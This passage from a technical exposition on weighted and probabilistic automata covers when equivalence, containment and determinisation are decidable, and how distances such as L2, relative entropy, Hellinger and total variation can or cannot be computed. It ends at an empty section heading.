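Programs that use floating-point numbers need some tolerance. In their implementation for probabilistic automata, Kiefer and colleagues treat two values, or two vectors, as equal if their relative difference is below a small threshold. But a tolerance on a few short strings doesn't bound the distance between two string functions. Suppose two one-state automata over the letter a both have initial weight 1 and final weight 0.001, but their loops have weights 0.999 and 0.9991. They agree on the empty string and differ by one part in 10,000 on a, so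 with a threshold of one in 1,000, the program would report them as equivalent. Yet over all strings, the first automaton's values add up to 1 and the second's to about 1.11, so their L1 distance is about 0.11.

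## For which weights and questions does no algorithm exist?

The basis method needs subtraction, which true/false and min-plus weights lack. Although min-plus weights are ordinary numbers, a min-plus automaton combines its paths by taking the minimum, and no operation undoes a minimum. For example, if the minimum of 3 and x is 3, then x can be 3 or any larger number.

### Losing the bound on counterexamples

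Equivalence is still decidable when the weights are true/false. After a string, two automata with N states in total have a vector of N true/false entries, which records the states they can be in. There are at most 2^N such vectors, so if the automata differ at all, they differ on a string of fewer than 2^N letters. An algorithm can guess that string letter by letter and store only the current vector, so it needs only polynomial memory.

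For example, take four cycles over the single letter a, with 2, 3, 5 and 7 states. In a cycle of p states, every state accepts except the one first reached after p − 1 letters. The automaton starts in all four cycles at once, so it rejects aⁿ only when n + 1 is divisible by 2, 3, 5 and 7. The shortest string that distinguishes this 17-state automaton from the one-state automaton that accepts every string therefore has 209 letters. Over a field, two inequivalent automata with 18 states in total always differ on some string of at most 17 letters.

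For min-plus weights, the number of states does not bound the length of the shortest string on which two automata differ. Blondel, Gaubert and Portier (2011) show this in *The set of realizations of a max-plus linear sequence is semi-polyhedral* with a two-state automaton over one letter. They use max-plus weights, but reversing the signs gives a min-plus automaton. Its first state has a loop of weight 0 and final weight c, and its second has a loop of weight 1 and final weight 0, so the value of aⁿ is the smaller of c and n. The automata for c = 1000 and c = 1001 agree on every string of up to 1,000 letters and differ on the string of 1,001 letters. Increasing c can make the shortest string on which two such automata differ arbitrarily long without adding a state.

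The dimension argument fails on the same example. After n letters, the automaton's vector is (0, n). A min-plus combination of vectors adds a constant to each vector and then takes the minimum in each entry. If (0, n) were a combination of the earlier vectors (0, 0) to (0, n − 1), at least one of them would need the constant 0 to make the first entry 0, but then the second entry would be at most n − 1. So no vector is a combination of earlier ones, and the spaces they span keep growing forever, even though the vectors have only two entries.

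This doesn't prove that equivalence is undecidable. We can compare the two automata above by looking at their weights, and a cleverer method might have worked in general.

### Krob's theorem

Daniel Krob proved that no algorithm can decide whether two nondeterministic min-plus automata are equivalent, a result published in 1994. Simon (1992) wrote in a newsgroup post, *Are there reductions from Hilbert's 10th problem?*, that an "overwhelming majority" had expected the problem to be decidable. Krob's proof translates Hilbert's tenth problem, the problem of deciding whether a given polynomial with integer coefficients has an integer zero, into a question about automata. Simon asked whether anyone knew of another problem in computer science, apparently unrelated to polynomials, that had been proved undecidable in this way.

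Almagor, Boker and Kupferman, in *What's Decidable About Weighted Automata?*, give a more direct proof based on two-counter machines. Such a machine is a program with two counters that start at 0. Its commands add 1 to a counter, subtract 1, jump to another command, jump to one of two commands depending on whether a counter is 0, or halt. No algorithm can decide for every such program whether it halts with both counters at 0. (Simulating a machine whose halting is undecidable is also a standard way to prove limits for recurrent neural networks.)

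The proof builds a min-plus automaton from a given program, with the program's commands as its letters, so a string is a possible record of a run. The automaton gives the value 1 to the record of a genuine run that halts with both counters at 0, and a value of at most 0 to every other string. It consists of five separate parts that all read the string. The value is the minimum over all paths, so a single path of weight 0 in any part is enough to bring it down to 0.

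One part checks that each command can follow the one before. Its path has weight 1 if the string ends correctly with a halt, and 0 otherwise. The other four parts, two for each counter, check the conditional jumps:

- The first part for a counter keeps a running total equal to the counter plus 1. Wherever the record takes a jump that requires a positive counter, a side path branches off, subtracts 1 and then keeps its total unchanged to the end. That total is at least 1 if the jump was right, and 0 if the counter was really 0.
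- The second part keeps a running total of 1 minus the counter. Wherever the record takes a jump that requires a zero counter, a side path branches off and keeps the current total. That total is 1 if the jump was right and at most 0 if it was wrong. The total also stays fixed after the halt, which exposes a counter that isn't 0 at the end.

In the paper's example, the program first tests whether the counter x is 0 and, if so, jumps to the halt command. Since x starts at 0, the correct record is that jump followed by a halt, and its value is 1. Another record takes the wrong branch, goes once around a loop and halts. Each of its commands can follow the one before, so it passes the first check. But at the wrong branch the total for x is 1, the side path lowers it to 0, and the record's value is 0.

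So the program halts with both counters at 0 exactly when some string has a value above 0. Call the automaton A, and let Z be an automaton that gives every string the value 0. Putting A and Z side by side produces an automaton that gives each string the smaller of their two values. This combined automaton is equivalent to A exactly when A is at most 0 on every string, so an algorithm for equivalence would solve the halting problem. A uses only the weights −1, 0 and 1. Adding 1 to every transition weight in both automata raises each string's value by its length and leaves the comparison unchanged, so equivalence is undecidable even when all weights are 0, 1 or 2.

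The proof uses the weight of a path to store a counter of any size, and the minimum over paths to require several counters to be right at once. Equivalence is decidable for deterministic min-plus automata, which have only the first ability, and for true/false automata, which have only the second.

### Restrictions that make equivalence decidable again

If B is deterministic, each string has at most one path through it, so reversing the signs of B's weights reverses the sign of its value. Running A and the negated B in parallel then gives a min-plus automaton for A − B. A shortest-path algorithm can check in polynomial time whether the value of this automaton ever falls below 0. If A is also deterministic, the same method works for B − A, so equivalence can be checked in polynomial time too.

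If only B is deterministic, whether A is at least B on every string is again a shortest-path problem. Whether A is at most B on every string is undecidable, since Krob's theorem rules out an algorithm even when B is Z. Surprisingly, equivalence is still decidable, and Almagor and colleagues prove that it is PSPACE-complete. Their algorithm first checks that A and B give finite values to the same strings, then rules out a negative value of A − B before looking for a positive one. If there is no negative value, the automaton for A − B has no cycle of negative total weight. A standard reweighting then makes all its weights non-negative but adds the same constant to every string's value. Once a path's total exceeds that constant, it stays above it, so the algorithm has only finitely many totals to track.

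Equivalence can remain undecidable even when one of the automata is fixed in advance, if that automaton is nondeterministic. Almagor and colleagues cite a proof of this for one particular automaton.

Limiting the number of accepting paths can make equivalence decidable. An automaton is finitely ambiguous if some constant k bounds the number of accepting paths of every string. Hashiguchi and Ishiguro studied this case for automata whose weights stand for gains in *Decidability of the equivalence problem of finitely ambiguous finance automata*, and in 2002 they and Jimbo published a proof that equivalence is decidable. The total of each path depends only on how often it uses each transition. By following all the accepting paths of both automata at once, we can therefore use linear inequalities between whole numbers to express whether some path of one automaton can have a lower total than every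 path of the other, and it is decidable whether such inequalities have a solution.

Decidability does not extend much further. Equivalence is already undecidable when the number of accepting paths grows only in proportion to the length of the string, as it does in the counter-machine proof, where a side path branches off at each conditional jump. *Determinisation and Unambiguisation of Polynomially-Ambiguous Rational Weighted Automata* (Jecker, Mazowiecki and Purser, 2023) notes that one can tell in polynomial time whether an automaton is finitely ambiguous.

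Another way to get a decidable problem is to ask a weaker question. *The Big-O Problem for Max-Plus Automata is Decidable (PSPACE-Complete)* (2023) shows that it is decidable whether one automaton's function f is at most c·g + c for some constant c, where g is the other automaton's function. However, this test ignores constant factors, so an automaton that gives a string its length and one that gives it twice its length pass in both directions.

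### Inequalities over a field

With rational weights, equivalence is easy to test, but inequalities are not. Two such inequality problems are containment, which means deciding whether one automaton's value is at most another's on every string, and threshold, which means deciding whether some string has a value above a given number.

A two-state automaton that gives aⁿ the value n − 100 shows why the basis method cannot answer these questions. Its values on the empty string and on a are −100 and −99, and these determine all the others, because the vector of aⁿ is n times the vector of a, minus (n − 1) times the vector of the empty string. If both basis values were zero, every such combination would be zero. But if both are negative, the combination need not be negative, because one coefficient is negative. Here the value first exceeds zero at 101 letters.

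Mazowiecki's *Automata and sequences* shows that, for min-plus weights, an algorithm for either equivalence or containment (whether A is at most B) would give one for the other. Two automata A and B are equivalent exactly when each is at most the other, and A is at most B exactly when the minimum of A and B is equivalent to A. Over the rationals, a containment algorithm would still decide equivalence, but this way of reducing containment to equivalence fails because putting two automata side by side adds their values instead of taking the minimum.

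The threshold problem is undecidable even for Rabin's reactive automata, which read a string and accept it with some probability. Daviaud (2018) credits the proof to Paz, Bertoni and others, who start from Post's correspondence problem. The input to that problem is a list of pairs of words, and the task is to decide whether some non-empty sequence of pairs, with repetitions allowed, spells the same word when the first words are joined as when the second words are joined. No algorithm can do this for every list. For example, the pairs (1, 12) and (21, 1), taken once each in this order, spell 121 both ways.

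One version of the proof gives each pair a letter and writes all the words in the digits 1 and 2. We can then read a word as a base-three fraction between 0 and 1, so that 12 stands for 1/3 + 2/9 = 5/9. A three-state automaton can accept a sequence of pairs with probability equal to the number we get by joining their first halves into one word. On a pair whose first half is u, it moves from its starting state to a permanently accepting state with the probability that u stands for, stays in the starting state with probability (1/3)ⁿ, where n is the length of u, and otherwise moves to a permanently rejecting state. Let f be this automaton's acceptance probability, and let g be the acceptance probability of a similar automaton for the second halves.

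A third automaton combines them. With probability 1/4 it runs two independent copies of the first automaton and accepts unless both accept. With probability 1/4 it does the same with the second automaton. With probability 1/2 it runs one copy of each and accepts if both accept. Its total acceptance probability is

(1 − f²)/4 + (1 − g²)/4 + fg/2 = 1/2 − (f − g)²/4.

This reaches 1/2 exactly when f = g, that is, when the two words match. In the example, the first pair alone has f = 1/3 and g = 5/9, which gives about 0.488, while the two pairs together have f = g = 16/27, which gives 1/2. If the automaton also rejects the empty string, deciding whether any string reaches 1/2 solves Post's problem. For a strict threshold, one can give each string a bonus smaller than the least possible penalty for a mismatch.

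The basis method can decide whether f and g agree on every string, but Post's problem requires deciding whether they agree on at least one, and that string may be much longer than those used to build the basis.

Allowing a margin for error does not make the problem decidable either. According to *When are Emptiness and Containment Decidable* (2018), no algorithm can distinguish automata that accept some string with probability above 1/2 + ε from those that accept every string with probability at most 1/2, even if one of the two is guaranteed to hold. The highest acceptance probability therefore cannot be approximated in general. The threshold problem is undecidable even for a fixed number of states. For a one-letter alphabet, its decidability is equivalent to number-theoretic problems that had long been open by 2018.

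Here too, limits on ambiguity help. *Probabilistic Automata of Bounded Ambiguity* (2022) gives efficient algorithms for analysing finitely ambiguous automata.

Probabilistic automata that define distributions over strings behave differently, because their values sum to one. To check whether some string has probability above 0.01, one can add up the probabilities of all strings of length 0, 1, 2 and so on until the remaining probability is less than 0.01. Every longer string then has probability below 0.01, so only the finitely many strings already added up need checking. Containment, meaning that one distribution is at most the other on every string, is also easy to check, because two distributions that both sum to one can satisfy it only if they are equal.

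But allowing a constant factor makes containment undecidable again. Let R be a reactive automaton over s letters, and let G be the distribution that gives each string of n letters the probability (1/2)(1/(2s))ⁿ. Multiplying R's value on each string by G's and dividing by the sum Z of these products gives a distribution F. Both F and Z are easy to compute. R accepts every string with probability at most 1/2 exactly when F is at most 1/(2Z) times G on every string. So no algorithm can decide, given two distributions and a constant, whether the first distribution is at most the constant times the second on every string.

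### Determinisation

Equivalence is decidable for deterministic min-plus automata, but not every min-plus automaton has a deterministic equivalent. For example, one that doesn't assigns each string of a's and b's the smaller of its number of a's and its number of b's. It has one path that counts a's and another that counts b's. After n a's, the first path's weight is n higher than the second's, but n + 1 b's would then make it the lower of the two. A deterministic automaton would have to store this difference, which can be arbitrarily large. In general, a min-plus automaton has a deterministic equivalent exactly when there is a bound B such that a path whose weight is more than B above the minimum can never become the lowest-weight path later.

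Mehryar Mohri asked in the 1990s whether an algorithm can decide if a min-plus automaton has an equivalent deterministic one. The question stayed open for about three decades, until Shaull Almagor, Guy Arbel and Sarai Sheinvald answered it in *Determinization of Min-Plus Weighted Automata is Decidable* (SODA 2026). Their algorithm runs two searches in parallel. The first goes through every deterministic automaton and tests whether it is equivalent to the given one, which is possible because one of the two is deterministic. The second looks for a finite certificate that the gaps are unbounded. Most of the proof shows that such a certificate exists whenever no equivalent deterministic automaton does. One of the searches therefore always succeeds, but the proof sets no limit on how long that takes.

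Almagor, Arbel and Sheinvald (2026) gave the first upper bound on the running time in *A Complexity Bound for Determinisation of Min-Plus Weighted Automata*. They compute a number from the automaton such that any larger gap rules out a deterministic equivalent, so a single check is enough. The running time is primitive recursive, meaning that a program can compute a bound on it using only loops whose number of rounds is known when they start. Such a bound can still exceed any fixed tower of exponentials, whereas the only lower bound in the earlier paper is PSPACE-hardness.

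This is consistent with Krob's theorem and shows more precisely where the undecidability lies. Given two min-plus automata, we can now decide whether each has a deterministic equivalent. If only one does, they are not equivalent. If both do, we can search for a deterministic version of one and compare it with the other. Equivalence must therefore be undecidable for pairs in which neither automaton has a deterministic equivalent, since otherwise it would be decidable for all pairs.

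Over a one-letter alphabet, equivalence is decidable for all min-plus automata. Almagor, Jecker and colleagues (2026), in *Representing One Letter Weighted Automata over the Tropical Semiring*, turn an n-state automaton in polynomial time into at most n deterministic ones, each with at most 2n² + n states, whose minimum is the original function. Their argument is that a cheapest path for a long string spends nearly all its time on a cycle with the lowest average weight it can reach. The minimum of finitely many deterministic automata is finitely ambiguous, so the theorem of Hashiguchi and his co-authors applies. But a single deterministic automaton may still not exist, as with the sequence 0, 1, 0, 2, 0, 3 and so on, and deciding whether one does is coNP-complete. (This means that it is as hard as any problem whose "no" answers have short, easily checked proofs.)

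Bell and Smertnig proved that determinisation is also decidable for rational weights. Jecker and colleagues showed that polynomial memory is enough if the number of accepting paths grows at most polynomially with the length of the string. These results don't affect equivalence testing, because the basis method works whether or not the automata are deterministic.

The following table arranges the results by weights and question. It covers only one of the two threshold questions for min-plus automata. The other, whether some string has a weight below a given value, is a shortest-path problem and takes polynomial time.

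| Weights | Are two automata equal on every string? | Is one at most the other on every string? | Does some string exceed a given value? | Does a deterministic equivalent exist? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True/false | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | polynomial time | always |
| Rational | polynomial time | undecidable | undecidable | decidable |
| Min-plus, unrestricted | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable (PSPACE-complete without negative weights) | decidable in primitive recursive time |
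| Min-plus, finitely ambiguous | decidable | decidable | decidable | decidable |
| Min-plus, one letter | decidable | decidable | decidable | coNP-complete |
| Min-plus, deterministic | polynomial time | polynomial time | polynomial time | always |

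## Which distances between probabilistic automata can be computed exactly?

Some distances between two rational automata are easy to compute exactly, even though no algorithm can decide whether one automaton's value is at most the other's on every string. The simplest such distance is the L2 distance, which adds up the squares of the differences between their values. Unlike an absolute value, each square expands into products of the two automata's values.

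### The L2 distance

Let f and g be the string functions of the two automata. Since (f − g)² = f² − 2fg + g² on every string, the squared L2 distance is

Σ f(w)² − 2 Σ f(w)g(w) + Σ g(w)²,

where each sum runs over all strings w. If f and g are probability distributions, Σ f(w)g(w) is the probability that the two machines generate the same string when they run independently. Lyngsø, Pedersen and Nielsen (1999), in *Measures on Hidden Markov Models*, call this the co-emission probability. They wanted to compare families of related biological sequences by comparing the hidden Markov models that represent them.

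To compute it, we build a product automaton, which runs both machines on the same string at once. Its states are pairs, as in the squared automaton from Černý and Seppelt's proof, but here each pair has one state from each machine. We multiply the two machines' corresponding initial, transition and final weights. Each path through the product automaton is then a pair of paths for the same string, so the product automaton gives a string w the value f(w)g(w).

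We still have to add up these values over infinitely many strings. For each state q of the product automaton, let y(q) be the sum over all strings when the automaton starts in q. The empty string contributes the final weight of q, and reading any other string starts with a transition out of q. So y(q) equals the final weight of q plus, for each transition out of q, its weight times the value of y at the state it leads to. This gives one linear equation for each state. We solve these equations, multiply each y(q) by the initial weight of q, and add up the results.

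A and B have one state each, so each of the three sums takes a single equation.

| Machines | Loop weight | Final weight | Equation | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and A | 1/4 | 1/4 | y = 1/4 + y/4 | 1/3 |
| B and B | 1/9 | 4/9 | y = 4/9 + y/9 | 1/2 |
| A and B | 1/6 | 1/3 | y = 1/3 + y/6 | 2/5 |

The squared distance is 1/3 + 1/2 − 2 × 2/5 = 1/30, and the distance is about 0.183.

*A Canonical Form for Weighted Automata and Applications to Approximate Minimization* (Balle, Panangaden and Precup, 2015) gives the general solution in matrix form. Let C be the sum of the product automaton's transition matrices over all symbols, and let p and q be its initial and final vectors. The sum over all strings is then p(I − C)⁻¹q, where I is the identity matrix, if every eigenvalue of C has absolute value below 1. Probabilistic automata with non-negative weights meet this condition once we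 remove the useless states of the product.

With negative weights, the condition can fail even when the sum is finite. Suppose we add two states to A, each with initial weight 1 and a loop of weight 1, and give them final weights 1 and −1. Their paths cancel on every string, so A still computes the same function. But the product of this automaton with itself has loops of weight 1, which make I − C singular, so the equations have no unique solution. Balle and his co-authors therefore minimise the product automaton before summing. François Denis showed that the eigenvalues of a minimal automaton are always small enough to meet the condition if the absolute values it assigns to strings have a finite sum.

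If the two automata have m and n states, their product has mn states, and solving the equations by elimination takes about (mn)³ operations. Cortes and colleagues also describe an approximate method that needs much less memory, because it follows the transitions outward from the initial states and stops when the remainder is negligible. In the product of A and B, each further letter divides the remaining sum by 6, so summing over strings of up to nine letters gives the co-emission probability to within 0.00000001.

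The method requires a finite set of state pairs, which a probabilistic context-free grammar lacks because its rules can nest inside one another. De la Higuera, Scicluna and Nederhof (2014) prove in *On the Computation of Distances for Probabilistic Context-Free Grammars* that no algorithm can compute the L2 distance between two of these grammars. Their proof again uses Post's correspondence problem. Given a list of word pairs, they build one grammar that joins first words and another that joins second words, and each grammar appends a record of the pairs it used. Any string that both grammars can generate therefore gives a sequence of pairs that spells the same word both ways, which is a solution to Post's problem. The grammars' co-emission probability is positive exactly when such a solution exists.

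### A zero distance as an equivalence test

The L2 distance, like any distance that can be computed exactly, tests equivalence. The product of A and C has two states, each with initial weight 1/2 and final weight 1/4, and its four transitions each have weight 1/8. By symmetry both states have the same value y, where y = 1/4 + y/4, so y and the co-emission probability are both 1/3. The product of C with itself has four states and also gives 1/3. The squared distance is 1/3 + 1/3 − 2/3 = 0, so A and C are equivalent.

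This test is much slower than the basis method because it multiplies the numbers of states, whereas the difference automaton only adds them. For two automata with 600 states each, the product has 360,000 states, and elimination takes about 5 × 10¹⁶ operations, compared with about 2 × 10⁹ for each letter of the alphabet with the basis method.

### Higher even powers

The same expansion works for every even p, because |f − g|^p is then equal to (f − g)^p. The binomial theorem turns it into p + 1 terms, and each requires the sum of f(w)^i g(w)^(p−i) over all strings for some i from 0 to p. For p = 4 and the automata A and B, the calculation is

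1/15 − 4 × 2/23 + 6 × 4/35 − 4 × 8/53 + 1/5 ≈ 0.00078,

and the fourth root is about 0.167. That is already close to 1/6, the largest difference on any one string, which the Lp distance approaches as p grows. The terms of the calculation are as large as 0.69 but nearly cancel, so a program that rounds its numbers loses about three digits of accuracy.

In general, the i-th power of a string's value has a term for every combination of i of its paths, including combinations of different paths, so the product automaton must run i separate copies of the first machine and p − i of the second. If the machines have m and n states, the product has mⁱnᵖ⁻ⁱ states, and solving the equations takes time proportional to the cube of that number. Cortes and colleagues give a total running time of order (M + N)³ᵖ, where M and N count each automaton's states and transitions. This is polynomial for any fixed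 p but grows exponentially with p, so choosing a very large p is not a fast way to approximate the largest difference.

If both automata are unambiguous, no string's weight is a sum over several paths. We can then build the product automaton once and raise its transition weights to the required powers. This reduces the number of operations to the order of p(MN)³. For two automata of size 10 and p = 4, each of the five sums takes about a million operations, compared with a trillion by the general method.

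For odd p, the absolute value does not expand into products, because the sign of the difference depends on which automaton gives the string the larger value. A single probabilistic automaton needs no absolute value, since f is never negative, and Cortes and colleagues compute the sum of f(w)^p in polynomial time for every fixed whole number p, odd or even. But they prove that computing the Lp distance between two automata is NP-hard for every odd p, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows one.

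### Relative entropy

The relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, of f from g is the sum of f(w) log(f(w)/g(w)) over all strings w. It is the average, over strings drawn from f, of the logarithm of the ratio of their probability under f to their probability under g. It is zero only if the two distributions are equal, but it usually changes when f and g are swapped, and it is infinite if f can generate a string that g cannot. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

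When both automata are unambiguous, f(w) and g(w) are each a product of weights along one path. The logarithm of their ratio is then a sum with one term for each step, so we can collect it while following the path. Cortes and colleagues do this with the entropy semiring, whose weights are pairs of numbers that combine as follows:

- (x₁, y₁) + (x₂, y₂) = (x₁ + x₂, y₁ + y₂)
- (x₁, y₁) × (x₂, y₂) = (x₁x₂, x₁y₂ + x₂y₁)

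Relative entropy can be computed from the product automaton by using the pair (u, u log(u/v)) as the weight wherever the automaton combines a weight u of the first machine with a weight v of the second. Multiplying two such pairs gives a pair of the same form, with u₁u₂ in place of u and v₁v₂ in place of v. The path for a string w therefore has the weight (f(w), f(w) log(f(w)/g(w))), and summing over all paths gives the relative entropy as the second component. The first component of the sum is the total probability under f of the strings that g can generate. If this probability is below 1, the relative entropy is infinite.

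Summing the weights of all paths is called a "shortest-distance" problem because, in the min-plus semiring, the sum is the length of the shortest path. The Floyd–Warshall algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths, also works for other semirings if the sums around cycles converge. It takes time cubic in the size of the product automaton.

For A and B, the loop weight is the pair (1/2, ½ log(3/2)) and the final weight is (1/2, ½ log(3/4)). A takes its loop once on average and stops once, so the relative entropy is log(3/2) + log(3/4) = log(9/8), or about 0.118 nats. In the other direction, B takes its loop only 0.5 times on average, so the relative entropy is ½ log(2/3) + log(4/3), or about 0.085 nats.

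One can also group the contributions by state. A visits its only state twice on average, once before the loop and once before stopping, and each visit contributes ½ log(9/8), the relative entropy between the two machines' distributions over the next step. *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* (2026) uses this kind of decomposition, by state, symbol or transition, to measure how well a trained language model has learned particular parts of a deterministic automaton.

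When one of the two models is a neural network, though, the calculation is no longer exact. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) notes that efficient algorithms exist for deterministic automata but that we should not expect one for neural models. Researchers instead estimate the relative entropy from samples, sometimes including the part that depends only on the automaton, which is its entropy. *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (2024) compares transformers with n-gram models, which choose each symbol according to the n − 1 symbols before it. The entropy of an n-gram model can be computed exactly, but the running time is cubic in the number of possible contexts. With 64 symbols and n = 4, there are 262,144 contexts, and the cube of that is about 2 × 10¹⁶. The paper therefore uses test strings to estimate both the entropy and the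 part that involves the transformer.

Ambiguous automata are harder because a string's probability can be a sum over several paths. For example, the distribution from the first section that starts in one of two looping states gives aⁿ the probability 0.3 × 0.4ⁿ + 0.4 × 0.2ⁿ. The logarithm of this sum doesn't split into contributions from the two paths, so the entropy semiring no longer gives the right answer. Cortes, Mohri, Rastogi and Michael Riley proved in 2008 that computing the relative entropy of arbitrary probabilistic automata is PSPACE-complete. Even determining whether it is finite is hard, because that requires checking whether the second automaton can generate every string that the first can. This is the containment problem for nondeterministic finite automata, which is also PSPACE-complete.

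The relative entropy is the sum of f(w) log f(w) minus the sum of f(w) log g(w). If only g is unambiguous, we can still compute the second sum, because it does not need the logarithm of f. This lets us compare two deterministic approximations to an ambiguous automaton, provided the relative entropy of the original from each is finite. We may be unable to compute either relative entropy, but the first sum is the same in both, so we can compute their difference and learn which approximation is closer by this measure.

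Relative entropy also limits how much the probabilities that f and g give to any set of strings can differ: the difference is at most the square root of half the relative entropy. Jaeger, Mao and colleagues use this standard inequality in *Continuity Properties of Distances for Markov Processes*. For A and B, the bound is 0.243 in one direction and 0.206 in the other. The true maximum difference is 1/6, for the set that contains only the empty string.

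### The Hellinger distance

The Hellinger distance replaces the probabilities in the L2 distance with their square roots. Expanding the square gives

Σ (√f(w) − √g(w))² = 2 − 2 Σ √(f(w)g(w)),

and the distance is the square root of this number. (Some authors divide by 2 first.) A square root of a product is the product of the square roots, so for unambiguous automata Cortes and colleagues simply replace every weight in the product automaton with its square root and add up all paths. For ambiguous automata this fails, since the square root of a sum is not the sum of the square roots.

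The product of A and B has loop weight 1/6 and final weight 1/3. The sum of the square roots, s, is therefore √(1/3) / (1 − √(1/6)), or about 0.976, and the Hellinger distance is about 0.221. Unlike relative entropy, the Hellinger distance is symmetric and never exceeds √2. It also bounds the total variation distance, which lies between 1 − s and √(1 − s²), or between 0.024 and 0.219 for A and B.

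### What a small L2 distance can hide

Two distributions can have a tiny L2 distance even if they have no string in common. For example, one automaton might choose uniformly among the 20-letter strings over {a, b} that start with a, and another among those that start with b, so the first letter always identifies the automaton. Each gives probability 1/2¹⁹ to each of its 2¹⁹ strings. Their co-emission probability is zero, and each automaton's co-emission probability with itself is 1/2¹⁹. The squared L2 distance is therefore 1/2¹⁸, and the distance is 1/512, or about 0.002.

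The L2 distance is small here because it involves squaring. When a distribution spreads its probability over many strings, each probability is small and its square is much smaller. Batu, Fortnow and colleagues (2010) note in *Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions* that two distributions over n elements can be disjoint and still have an L2 distance of the order of 1/√n. They also use the fact that the L1 distance is at most √n times the L2 distance. In the example, there are 2²⁰ strings, so √n is 1,024. The L2 distance is 1/512, which gives a bound of 2. This bound is exact here but uninformative, because the L1 distance between any two distributions is at most 2.

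Long strings produce the same effect even when the distributions aren't disjoint. Jaeger and colleagues compare a fair coin with a slightly biased one and find that the L2 distance between their sequences of n tosses goes to zero as n grows. They reject the L2 distance because more tosses make the coins easier to tell apart. For a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6, the squared distance is 0.52ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ, so after 1,000 tosses the L2 distance is about 10⁻¹⁴². Yet checking whether more than 550 of those tosses are heads identifies the right coin over 99% of the time.

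Lyngsø and colleagues account for the overall size of the probabilities by treating each distribution as a vector with one entry per string and measuring the angle between the two vectors. The cosine of the angle is the co-emission probability of the two models divided by the square root of the product of their co-emission probabilities with themselves. Without this division, the co-emission probability is a poor measure of similarity, because a different automaton can match A more often than a copy of A does. A second copy of A matches a string from A with probability 1/3, while B does so with probability 2/5 and an automaton that always generates the empty string does so with probability 1/2.

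The angle is 90° for the two sets of 20-letter strings and very close to 90° for the coins. But a single string that both automata generate often can make it small. Suppose we change the two automata for 20-letter strings so that each generates the empty string with probability 0.1 and otherwise behaves as before. The squared probability of the empty string, 0.01, is thousands of times the sum of all the other squares in each vector, so the angle falls to about one degree. Yet 90% of the time, each automaton still generates a string that the other never generates.

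| Pair of distributions | L2 | Angle | Hellinger | Relative entropy | Total variation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 0.183 | 11.5° | 0.221 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| 20-letter strings starting with a or with b | 0.002 | 90° | 1.414 | infinite | 1 |
| The same, with the empty string at probability 0.1 | 0.002 | 1° | 1.342 | infinite | 0.9 |
| 1,000 tosses of a fair coin and of a 0.6 coin | 10⁻¹⁴² | 90° | 1.410 | 20.4 | over 0.99 |

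The Hellinger distance and the relative entropy show the difference in each of the last three rows, but the path method computes them only for unambiguous automata. The product construction computes the L2 distance and the angle in polynomial time even for ambiguous automata, but both are small in the third row.

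## Why is the total variation distance hard to compute?

As we saw, the total variation distance bounds the error in the probability of every set of strings, and for A and B it is 1/6. Strings of even length, for example, have probability 2/3 under A and 3/4 under B, a difference of 1/12. *On Computing the Total Variation Distance of Hidden Markov Models* (Kiefer, 2018) mentions a use in verification. If all the models in a family are within distance b of each other, computing the probability of a property in one model gives its probability in the others to within b.

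The distance also measures how well an observer can tell two automata apart. If a fair coin decides which of them generates a string, and we see only the string, our best guess is the automaton that gives it the higher probability. This guess is right with probability (1 + d)/2, where d is the distance. For A and B, we should guess B if the string is empty and A otherwise, which is right 7/12 of the time.

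Two automata differ most in probability on the set of strings to which the first gives at least as much probability as the second. If we could describe this set simply, we could compute its probability under each automaton and subtract. But suppose the first automaton gives a a higher probability than b at every step, and the second is the same with these two probabilities swapped. The set then consists of the strings with at least as many a's as b's, which no finite-state machine can recognise.

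### Hiding a clique in an automaton

Lyngsø and Pedersen (2001) proved in *Complexity of Comparing Hidden Markov Models* that computing the L1 or L∞ distance between two hidden Markov models is NP-hard. This is true even for acyclic automata, which generate only finitely many strings. Cortes and colleagues used a similar proof to extend the L1 result to the Lp distance for every odd p.

The proof starts from the maximum clique problem. A clique is a set of vertices in a graph that are all joined to one another, and finding the size of the largest one is NP-hard. Given a graph with vertices 1 to n, the proof builds a weighted automaton whose strings list sets of vertices in increasing order. The automaton has a separate row of states for each vertex i. A path along row i must read i, may read or skip each vertex joined to i, and must skip the rest. Every path has weight 1.

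The value of a set is therefore the number of its members that are joined to all its other members. A clique of k vertices has value k. Conversely, if a set has value k, the k members counted are all joined to one another, so they form a clique. So the largest value is the size of the largest clique.

The proof finds that value by comparing the automaton with constant automata, which give the same number i to each of the 2ⁿ sets. One example is a graph with four vertices, where 1, 2 and 3 are all joined to one another and 4 is joined only to 3.

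| i | Sets with value i | L1 distance from the constant i |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4 | 18 |
| 1 | 7 | 10 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 1 | 30 |
| 4 | 0 | 46 |

An algorithm for the L1 distance would give us the last column, from which we can calculate the middle one. For i = 3, the calculation is 16 − 2 × 30 + 46 = 2, which is twice the number of sets with value 3. This works because a set with value j contributes |i − j| to the distance. As i increases, the slope of this contribution changes only at i = j, where it rises by 2.

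For other odd p, a set contributes |i − j|^p, and the distances give n + 1 linear equations for the n + 1 unknown counts. Cortes and colleagues compute the determinant of these equations modulo 3 to show that they have a unique solution. Since x^p and x leave the same remainder when divided by 3 for every odd p, the determinant modulo 3 does not depend on p. It is nonzero unless n is a multiple of 3, and in that case one can add a vertex joined to all the others. For even p, |i − j|^p is a polynomial in i of degree p, so on large graphs the distances do not determine the counts.

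These automata do not yet define probability distributions. We can divide all values by n2ⁿ and give the remaining probability to one extra string, whose contribution to the distance is easy to compute. Agarwal and Thakkar's repair then makes the weights at each state sum to one.

The L∞ distance, the largest difference in probability on any one string, is hard to compute because finding the most probable string is hard. After scaling, the most probable set in the clique automaton is a largest clique. Suppose a second automaton shares no strings with a given acyclic automaton and gives each of its own strings a very small probability. The L∞ distance between the two is the probability of the acyclic automaton's most probable string. Lyngsø and Pedersen showed that even approximating this probability within a constant factor is NP-hard.

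### Independent coin tosses

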